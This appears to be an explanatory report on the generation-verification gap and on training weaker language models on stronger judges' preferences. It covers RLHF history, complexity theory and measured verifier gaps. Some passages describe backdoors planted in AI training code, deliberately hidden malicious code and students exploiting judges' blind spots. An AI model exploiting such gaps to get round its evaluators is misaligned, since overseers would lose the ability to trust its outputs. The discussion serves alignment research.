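# The generation-verification gap and whether a weaker model can learn from a stronger judge's preferences

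## Generating, judging and training on judgements

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. A person who can't write a good sonnet can often pick the better of two, and many proofs, summaries and computer programs are similar. Developers of large language models depend on this gap when they train a model on judgements of its answers, because the judge has to recognise good answers that the model does not yet produce reliably.

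Suppose a small language model, the student, writes eight answers to a prompt. A larger model, the judge, indicates which answers are better but doesn't write or correct any. A training algorithm then adjusts the student so that answers like the preferred ones become more probable, and the cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. The judge may be able to solve problems that the student can't, but the student never sees those solutions because it learns only from its own answers.

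Training runs roughly like this are common. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a study of how to generate marking criteria automatically, the students included Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's open model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The students wrote eight answers per query, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged them criterion by criterion.

### Answers as samples

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers y to a prompt x, usually written p(y | x).

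Sampling means drawing one answer from this distribution. The software picks the first token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the next token. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, so a single student can generate eight answers for a judge to choose from. Training changes the model's parameters and therefore the probabilities, so anything a student learns makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

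If a student's sampled answer to a mathematics problem is correct with probability q, then k independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − q)^k, and at least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| | One answer | At least one of 8 | At least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| Problem B | 5% | 34% | almost 100% |
| Problem C | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.1% |
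| Average | 18% | 44% | 67% |

The bottom row is the student's expected pass@k for k = 1, 8 and 1,000. Pass@k is the share of problems where at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Best-of-n uses the extra samples by drawing n answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. On these three problems, a judge that always recognised a correct answer would bring best-of-8 to 44% accuracy, equal to pass@8. A judge that chose at random would get 18%, equal to pass@1. No judge can beat pass@8 by choosing among eight answers, because it can't pick a correct answer when all eight are wrong. Best-of-n also doesn't change the student, so every question requires generating n answers and running the judge. Training on judgements is meant to make the student produce the better answer on the first try.

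### Style, reliability and new abilities

When a judge prefers the student's answers after training, the student may have improved only in style, for example by writing longer, politer or better laid out answers without getting more of them right. It may have become more reliable, succeeding more often at tasks it could already do sometimes. Or it may have gained a new ability and now solve problems on which it previously had practically no chance.

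The worked example shows how easy it is to confuse the last two. Suppose training raises the student's chance of answering correctly on each attempt to 95% on problem A and 60% on problem B, and leaves problem C unchanged. Pass@1 rises from 18% to 52%, and pass@8 from 44% to 67%, but pass@1,000 stays at 67%. The student has become much more reliable on A and B but no better at C, though a reader who saw only pass@1 and pass@8 might conclude that it had learned to solve something new.

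"Lacked" cannot mean a probability of exactly zero, since a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. On problem C, where the student has a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly, it would need about 700,000 samples for an even chance of at least one correct answer. Whether that counts as having the ability is a matter of convention, so two researchers who choose different values of k can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Large values of k can also mislead when answers are short, because a student that keeps guessing numbers will eventually get the right one without valid reasoning.

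### Imitating a teacher and being judged

The older way to pass on a strong model's abilities is to have it write the answers that a student model trains on. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a teacher, which writes a target answer, from a critic, which labels the better of two answers. The critic is a judge in this report's sense. Learning from a teacher is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it raises the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, even if the student would never have written anything like it. When a student learns from a judge, it writes the answers itself and the judge only evaluates them.

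A verdict carries far less information than a teacher's answer. A preference between two answers is worth at most one bit and a complete ranking of eight about 15 bits, while an answer of a few hundred tokens can contain thousands. But models don't always learn better from more information. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), models had to write programs that a proof checker would accept. Imitating the benchmark's reference proofs left a model worse than before training, while reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own attempts, brought it to 93.5% on code generation. A finished proof shows what a completed repair looks like, but not which repair to try next. The judge in this case was a program that makes no errors of taste, so the result supports learning from one's own attempts more than it supports learning from another model's opinions.

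Many training recipes fall between teaching and judging. Sharma and colleagues built each preference pair from one teacher answer and one student answer, because this worked better than pairing two student answers. Their students therefore saw the teacher's text even during the feedback part of training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and a teacher supplies probabilities for every token. These probabilities carry much more information than a verdict, so the method amounts to teaching even though the student wrote the text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to merge more than ten specialist models into one open-weight model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

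"Weaker" and "stronger" here refer to ability on a stated task, and size is a poor guide to that ability. The base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token, while the older DeepSeek-V3.2 uses 37 billion. The smaller model scores higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge (68.3 against 65.5), but lower on the programming test BigCodeBench (56.8 against 63.9).

Judging answers is a separate task from generating them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that people and models can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it. Sharma and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that language models are often better at generating answers than at telling them apart. A model that answers better than the student is therefore at most a promising judge until someone measures how well it judges.

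### From human judges to model judges

The current methods developed from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. They used the choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any behaviour a numerical score, and trained the agent to score highly. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

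That robot started from random movement, so it gained an ability it had lacked from judgements alone. It helped that the robot could easily make a huge number of attempts, and that a judge can tell from a short clip which of two failed flips came closer. On the video game Qbert, where short clips can be confusing to watch, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models. They first fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and used reinforcement learning to raise the first model's scores. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model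 ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Training on judgements had therefore improved the smaller model beyond the examples it started from. Part of the gain was style, since the models trained on judgements wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of their advantage over imitating models at 6.7 billion parameters.

Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same three steps to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made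 up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. RLHF seems to have mostly improved reliability here, since GPT-3 could also summarise code or answer questions about it, but only with more careful prompting.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgements, while people continued to label helpfulness. They gave the model a harmful request, two answers and a written principle, and asked which answer was better. They named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm.

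Bai and colleagues present the method as self-improvement, and the judge in that experiment was not meant to be stronger than the student. In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers when told to, so it could already produce the behaviour that the judge later rewarded. The original RLAIF experiment therefore tested whether a model can judge by a written rule, and left open what a weak student could learn from a more capable judge.

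### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use a program as the judge wherever a program can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that a program returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and is harder for a student to exploit than a learned reward model. For open-ended requests, which a program can't check, many developers have moved to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies one at a time. In the version described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, if two virtues have weights of 5 and 3 and a fault has a weight of −4, an answer with only the first virtue and the fault earns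 (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

The largest open-weight models combine several kinds of judge. The Chinese company Z.ai uses fixed rules, trained reward models and language models that write out an assessment, because each fails in a different way, according to its technical report *GLM-5* (2026). For mathematics, science and code, the model generates 32 answers to each prompt, and judge models or automatic checks mark each answer right or wrong. Z.ai chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. A stronger model can therefore help choose the problems as well as grade the answers.

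Other developers do without a stronger judge. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models and trained the same network both to write answers and to grade them against rubrics. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, also used no stronger teacher. They compared a model's answers in pairs and changed the criteria during training. Human readers preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that training can use the generation-verification gap without a stronger model, but weaker evidence about the trained model's ability, because a win rate in creative writing does not separate style from other qualities.

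Preference pairs can also be labelled without a judge. The Allen Institute for AI trained *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model, partly on pairs judged by a GPT model and partly on pairs labelled by a rule of thumb. The rule comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which counted a three-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's without judging either. Replacing the rule with judgements from the far stronger GPT-4o gave comparable results on all but one benchmark. The Olmo developers found that the two kinds of pair complemented each other, so the judge did add something. However, other models wrote both answers in the rule-based pairs, so the student was again trained on text it had not produced.

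Published recipes rarely isolate the effect of training a weak student on a strong judge's preferences. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems with rubric-like criteria in their training or data, and notes that developers often document these practices only in part. Z.ai and DeepSeek also finish training with on-policy distillation, in which teacher models supply token-by-token probabilities. The released models' benchmark scores therefore don't show how much of an ability came from judgements and how much from distillation.

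## Why checking an answer can be easier than producing it

The oldest argument for a generation-verification gap comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how many steps a problem takes to solve.

### Gödel's letter, P and NP

In March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann that one can easily build a machine to decide whether a logical formula F has a proof n symbols long (Gödel, 1956). The crudest such machine would try every string of n symbols. Gödel defined φ(n) as the largest number of steps a machine takes on any formula for a given n, and asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. A mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless.

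Checking whether one string is a valid proof is quick, but the number of candidate strings, N, is huge. With 50 symbols and proofs 100 symbols long, N is about 10^170. Since log N is proportional to the proof length n, Gödel was asking whether a machine could cut the work from about N steps to about log N or (log N)². He thought this quite possible, because mathematicians already knew shortcuts of that size for some finite problems. He also wondered whether there was one for testing whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a fast test for primes in 2002, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for finding proofs.

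According to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, the letter came to light only around 1989 and is arguably the first formulation of the question now called P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In Gödel's problem, the certificate is the proof. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking program V such that the answer for an input x is "yes" exactly when V accepts x together with some certificate c whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of x.

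Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking program can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Whether every problem in NP is also in P remains an open question. If some are not, their answers are quick to check but slow to find. Swamy and colleagues cite Gödel's letter in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* when they explain why RLHF works.

### A worked case

Take the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 92. Do some of them add up to 200? This is a case of the subset sum problem, which is in NP. If someone proposes 14, 41, 66 and 79, checking takes three additions and a comparison: 14 + 41 = 55, 55 + 66 = 121, and 121 + 79 = 200.

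Someone without a proposed subset has to search for one. Each of the eight numbers is either in the subset or out of it, so there are 2^8 = 256 subsets, and only one of them works. Adding up every subset separately would take 769 additions.

A better method splits the list into two halves of four numbers, each with 16 possible sums. The solver subtracts each right-half sum from 200 and looks for the result among the left-half sums. For example, 66 + 79 = 145 leaves 55, and the left half contains 14 + 41 = 55. This method needs 32 sums instead of 256.

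| Numbers in the list | Additions to check a proposal | Subsets to try one by one | Sums with the list split in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | at most 7 | 256 | 32 |
| 50 | at most 49 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 67 million |
| 100 | at most 99 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.3 × 10^15 |

Each extra number in the list requires at most one more addition to check an answer, but it doubles the work of the exhaustive search and multiplies the work of the split search by about 1.4. A computer that tried a billion subsets a second would need about 40 trillion years to try all the subsets of 100 numbers.

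The easy check exists only for "yes" answers. If the target is 204, no subset works, and the solver has no short list of numbers that proves this, so a sceptic would have to repeat the search. Nobody has found a type of short certificate that covers every "no" case of subset sum. Claims such as "this program has no bugs" are similarly hard to check, because one bug refutes the claim but no single observation confirms it.

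An easy check also doesn't help anyone find the answer. A student that guessed subsets of the eight numbers at random would pick the right one about once in 256 attempts, and a perfect judge could then reward it. With 100 numbers and only one correct subset, the student would practically never pick it, so the judge would have nothing to reward.

### What the theory leaves open

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96% confident that they do. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that satisfiability, a standard NP problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time in the worst case. He raised it by a point when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.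 Their proofs show that computing the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries in an n-by-n table, takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in n. For some NP problems, then, finding an answer is probably much harder than checking one, but it would be wrong to assume that finding one always takes exponential time.

P versus NP also concerns worst cases. Gödel defined φ(n) as a maximum over all formulas, so a single family of very hard formulas would make it large even if most formulas were easy. Subset sum, for example, is hard only when the numbers are very long. If all 100 numbers in a list are below 100, their total is below 10,000, and a computer can quickly fill in a table of which totals are reachable after each number, because the table has fewer than a million entries. The questions people ask language models are not chosen to be worst cases, so complexity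 theory can't predict how large the gap will be on them.

For problems in P, the theory doesn't imply any gap. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking a sum takes about as much work as computing it. Many tasks people give to language models, such as advising on a career, are not in NP because nobody can write a program that recognises a correct answer.

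### Checks that someone prepares in advance

Quick checks in training are usually possible because somebody did the laborious part beforehand, which Wei calls front-loading. A competition mathematics problem may take an hour to solve, but with an answer key a program can mark a thousand attempts in a second. The program compares only the final answers, so an attempt that reaches the right number through bad reasoning also gets full marks.

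A unit test does the same job for code. It runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. A test for a sorting program might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 for every input would pass this test, so whoever writes a useful set of tests has to think of many inputs, including awkward ones.

Proof checkers are the strictest of these tools. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes every definition and step of a proof as code, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November 2026 to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's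 proof of VP ≠ VNP came a few days later, with a 70-page paper and 73,000 lines of Lean. According to Aaronson, such checking certifies a proof to a standard well beyond what journals normally require.

Lean checks the 17.4 million lines, which no person could read carefully. But it can't establish whether the theorem in the code is the one the mathematicians had in mind. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), people still have to look for missing assumptions and altered definitions. That means reading the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which are a tiny part of the code. Whoever writes the proof has to make it checkable, and in these cases a model wrote it.

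Authors can also release a proof before anyone has checked it in full. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and it withdrew three of them the next day, according to another article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). That is a small share, but it counts only withdrawals within a day. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, even one with a single wrong sign that a person reading a long calculation could easily miss.

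Human readers can still check a short proof quickly. The same article describes an OpenAI model's eight-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. These hypothetical exceptions had obstructed number theorists for decades. Within weeks the mathematician Ben Green had a five-page version, which a specialist can check in hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman said that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP. This is weak evidence because one theorem can't show how the computation needed for search grows with proof length. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, concluded instead that what counts as obvious is relative, and that many open problems turned out to be obvious to AI. On that view, the size of the gap depends on who is searching as well as on the problem.

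### Where checking is the harder job

For some tasks, checking an answer is harder than producing it. John Wentworth (2022) gives the halting problem as an example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, such as one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program stops. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, including whether it ever produces a harmful output.

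A commenter on Wentworth's post gave a simpler case. Anyone can multiply two primes, such as 101 and 103, and state that 10,403 is a product of two primes. A reader who sees only 10,403 has to find the factors, which takes far more work than the multiplication when the numbers are several hundred digits long. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, similarly notes that it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether given data is an encrypted picture of a dog. In both cases the writer starts with a certificate, the primes or the original picture, and doesn't share it. If the writer shared 101 and 103, the reader could quickly check the claim.

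Hidden flaws in code are harder to check for, because the writer may not know about them or may want to conceal them. Leike points out that an evaluator who suspects sabotage can't simply run the code to see what happens, and that rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw. In his example, an attacker who controls only the source of random numbers in an AI training program can plant a backdoor, a concealed behaviour that a particular input triggers. An evaluator who has never heard of this trick will miss it.

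Arguments and essays that depend on facts pose a similar problem. A writer can make twenty claims in a paragraph, and Wei observes that checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. Reasoning is little help in checking the date of a treaty or the dose of a drug, so the checker has to know the fact already or look it up.

Sometimes the evidence needed to check an answer doesn't exist yet. Testing a new diet takes years, even though proposing it takes one sentence. Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes a product that works only if all 100 people who build it do their parts correctly. Even after the product fails at launch, a worker who made one connector may have no practical way to find out whether the connector was at fault. A judge that scored this worker's output by the final result would mostly be measuring other people's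 mistakes.

### The dispute between Leike and Wentworth

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most of that research while people evaluated the results. This plan makes sense only if evaluating research takes much less effort than doing it, and he argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can assess staff in a fraction of the time the work takes.

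Leike's most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours by his estimate, and four reviews of three hours each take 12. When the organisers had separate committees review the same papers, the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, but two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about 62%. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, and Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he made the claim for "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

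Wentworth objects that the intuition rests on a biased sample. People who cite P versus NP are thinking of problems in NP, which by definition have answers that are easy to check. The claim is then only that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy. He thinks everyday examples have the same bias, because people tend to outsource jobs whose results they can inspect.

A commenter on the post replied that whoever commissions the work can reject anything unclear. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth answered that refusal works only when the checker knows that something is unclear. An adversary will look for answers that seem obviously fine but are not,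 and the checker has to handle every answer the adversary might choose.

They also disagreed about how many flaws a checker has to catch. Wentworth wrote that if missing an error in a paper carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review one. The commenter replied that if making an error carried the same penalty, nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that delegation needs only a reasonable chance of catching fraud. The commenter also distinguished finding a security flaw from confirming one someone else has reported. Leike relies on the same distinction in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he proposes that one model point out possible bugs in another model's code and a person confirm them. But another reader of Wentworth's post noted that people can keep fixing reported bugs one at a time without ever having reason to believe that none remain.

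Some of this could be tested. The commenter asked for examples of security flaws that are hard to recognise even after somebody has pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so a lack of known examples proves little, and suggested looking in contests for obfuscated code. The commenter said that laypeople can quickly recognise the tricks in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, once somebody explains them. The commenter added that code has a ground truth, since anyone who says a program is vulnerable can prove it by breaking in. This seems right for software, but a person who says that an argument about a policy's distant effects is flawed has no similar way to prove it.

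In the 2024 post, Wentworth applied the argument to household goods. He expects that closely researching almost any object in his house would reveal faults that make his life worse and that he missed when he bought it. He also argues that choosing the best fridge for his long-term values isn't in NP, since he couldn't write a program to recognise the right choice. A commenter agreed but thought this was because nobody has stated the task precisely, which has little to do with how much computation it needs. Others objected that unnoticed faults don't settle the original question, because a buyer who overlooks a fault in a fridge would still find it far harder to build a better one.

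Leike and Wentworth can both be right, because Leike is comparing the difficulty of checking an answer with that of producing one, while Wentworth is asking whether the checking is good enough. Preference training is relatively forgiving. The judge only has to pick the better of two answers, it can mark down answers it can't follow, and its occasional random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of comparisons. But if the judge overlooks the same kind of flaw every time, training pushes the student towards that flaw, as an adversary would, even though nobody intends it.

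### Verifier's law

Wei turned the asymmetry into a prediction about which abilities AI will acquire. His "verifier's law" holds that training AI on a task gets easier in proportion to how easily someone can check the solutions, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He means verifiable in a specific sense:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
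- many checks can run at once
- the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely
- solutions can be ranked by quality, beyond a simple pass or fail

One example is the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size. A computer can immediately check whether a proposed arrangement is valid and rank any two valid arrangements by the size of the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes programs and keeps the ones that score well, found better solutions to problems of this kind. Ranking lets a learner improve before it succeeds outright. In Christiano and colleagues' work with a simulated robot, judges ranked failed backflips by saying which of two attempts was closer to a successful one.

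The law is a rule of thumb, since Wei doesn't give a unit for either ease of training or verifiability. He supports it by noting that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of those were easy to verify. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This is Wentworth's selection problem again, because tasks that are hard to verify rarely become benchmarks, so there is little record of whether AI learned them. The condition that a task be possible to solve is also important. A subset sum problem with 100 very long numbers is easy to verify, but a student that guesses at random will never learn to solve it.

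### Computational, factual and aesthetic gaps

Researchers use "generation-verification gap" to mean several things, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three of them. One is the computational gap, the kind P versus NP describes, where a solver has to search for an answer and a checker doesn't. Mathematics and programming have many of these gaps, and whether an answer is right is usually a matter of fact that a program can check.

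On factual questions, the generation-verification gap resembles the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. A model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly and still fail on "What is the capital of France?" The first question only requires choosing between yes and no, while the second requires choosing the right tokens in sequence from the model's whole vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. The difficulty of the check depends heavily on the alternatives, since almost any model can reject "banana" as the capital of France, but rejecting "London" requires some knowledge.

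Extra computation does little to close a factual gap, though it closes a computational one. One of the invented facts, for example, was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease. A judge that has learned this fact can confirm it, but a student that has never seen the word would almost never write it, so the judge would have almost no chance to approve it. The student might still learn from the same judge to answer "I don't know."

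Aesthetic gaps concern qualities, such as good prose, that people can recognise even when they cannot explain or produce them. Davidson and colleagues note that language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. No test can settle a disagreement about such a preference, so it is hard to tell whether a judge has good taste or merely consistent taste. Many answers involve all three gaps at once. A summary can be accurate and well reasoned but badly written, and a preference label reduces the judge's view of all three qualities to one choice.

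Each of these gaps depends on the judge understanding what it reads. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West, Lu and colleagues questioned whether language models do. They compared models with people at producing answers, choosing the right answer from a set, and answering questions about text or images that the models had generated. The models often matched or beat people at producing answers but did worse than people on the other two tasks, which tested understanding. The researchers proposed that models learn to reproduce expert work directly, whereas people normally have to understand a subject before they can write about it like an expert.

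The comparison was with people, so it doesn't show that the models were worse at judging than at generating in absolute terms, and newer models may differ. It is still another reason to measure how well a model judges before relying on it. Another reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that, in complexity theory, checking the answer to a yes-or-no problem can never be much harder than solving the problem, because anyone who can solve it can check an answer by solving it again and comparing. That argument doesn't cover a language model that gives a quick verdict without solving the problem again.

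## How large the gap is in language models

Preference training needs a judge that can tell better answers from worse ones among those the student writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure how much a judge's scores help in *Mind the Gap*. A generator model answers each question many times, and a verifier scores the answers. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers after weighting them by the verifier's scores, minus their accuracy before weighting.

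### Measuring the gap with a filter

Let J(f) be the average accuracy of generator f. The verifier g scores each answer, and a rule w turns the score into a weight. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each question again add up to one, gives a reweighted generator f[w]. The gap is then

gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

The simplest rule gives a weight of 1 to answers that reach a threshold score and 0 to the rest, so the verifier acts as a filter. When the same model f is both generator and verifier, gap(f, f) measures what it could gain by checking its own work.

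Suppose a generator answers a question 100 times and gets 40 answers right. The verifier accepts 80% of the right answers, which is 32, and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 18. Of the 50 accepted answers, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points.

A generator that is 99% accurate can't have a gap of more than one point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question and averages the results. In the example, the generator gained 24 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is 0.4.

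If a share p of the generator's answers are right, and the verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, the accuracy of the accepted answers is ap / (ap + b(1 − p)). The table below keeps a at 0.8 and b at 0.3 and varies only p.

| Right before filtering | Right after filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2.6% | 1.6 | 0.02 |
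| 10% | 22.9% | 12.9 | 0.14 |
| 40% | 64% | 24 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 91.4% | 11.4 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 0.62 |

When none of the generator's answers are right, the verifier accepts 30% of them. Even a perfect verifier wouldn't help, because it would reject every answer. When 1% of the answers are right, filtering more than doubles the accuracy, but almost all the accepted answers are still wrong.

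A model's average score may not show whether it has a gap, because the gap exists only where the model's answers to the same question vary in quality. A model that always gets the same 40 out of 100 questions right and the other 60 wrong scores 40%, but its gap is zero because no question has both right and wrong answers to choose between.

### Arithmetic, trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues measured the gap in open Qwen, Llama and Yi models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The researchers used base models, which have not been fine-tuned, because some developers already train models on the models' own filtered answers, and that training could distort the measurement.

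They asked the model for verdicts in several ways. In the multiple-choice method, the score is the probability the model gives to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the chain-of-thought method, the model writes a short justification, then a score out of ten or a plain verdict. They also ran knockout tournaments, in which the model compared answers in pairs.

The gaps were small. On GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems, keeping only the answers that a model had scored at 8 or more out of ten raised accuracy by at most 3.6 points. One likely reason is that the models were generous to themselves, since 10 was the most common score. The results for the Qwen-2 family show how much the gap depends on the task:

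| Qwen-2 model | School maths: accuracy | Gap | Trivia: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The wording of the request could matter more than the size of the model. With one multiple-choice filter, Qwen-1.5 gained 7.4 points on school maths at 7 billion parameters but lost 5.6 points at 14 billion. A loss, or negative gap, means the model preferred its wrong answers. Chain-of-thought verdicts gave smaller but steadier gains. The researchers conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves, but in their results the smallest Qwen-2 gained up to 4.6 points with some multiple-choice filters, though it lost 6.6 with another.

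The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. With scores out of ten, it rose from 1.6% to 14.3% between the smallest and largest Qwen-2 models, and from 0.4% to 12.2% in the Llama-2 family. Song and colleagues suggest that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. Some of this rise may come from how the relative gap is calculated rather than from better checking. In the worked example, the relative gap increases with the generator's accuracy even though the verifier never changes.

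The trivia came from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers. Models up to 72 billion parameters gained less than one point from filtering, and some lost accuracy. Song and colleagues had expected this. They reasoned that a model needs the same fact to check an answer as to produce it, and that it either learned that fact in training or didn't.

More surprisingly, most models gained nothing on Sudoku. Large Sudokus are a standard example of a problem that is much harder to solve than to check. The puzzles here were four by four, so a checker only had to look for repeated digits in 12 groups of four cells and confirm that the given digits were still in place. Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8% to about 26%, and Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, but Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B got slightly worse.

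The researchers hypothesise that this is because models have seen many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking Sudokus. If so, a task can be easy to check in principle and still have no gap for a particular model, because the theory describes what an efficient checking program could do, whereas a language model has to have learned to carry out the check.

### Strong verifiers and weak generators

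The most direct evidence on weak students and strong judges comes from Song and colleagues, who paired generators and verifiers of various sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. When they kept the generator fixed, the gap grew with the verifier's ability, which they measured by pre-training computation. When they kept the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator became more capable.

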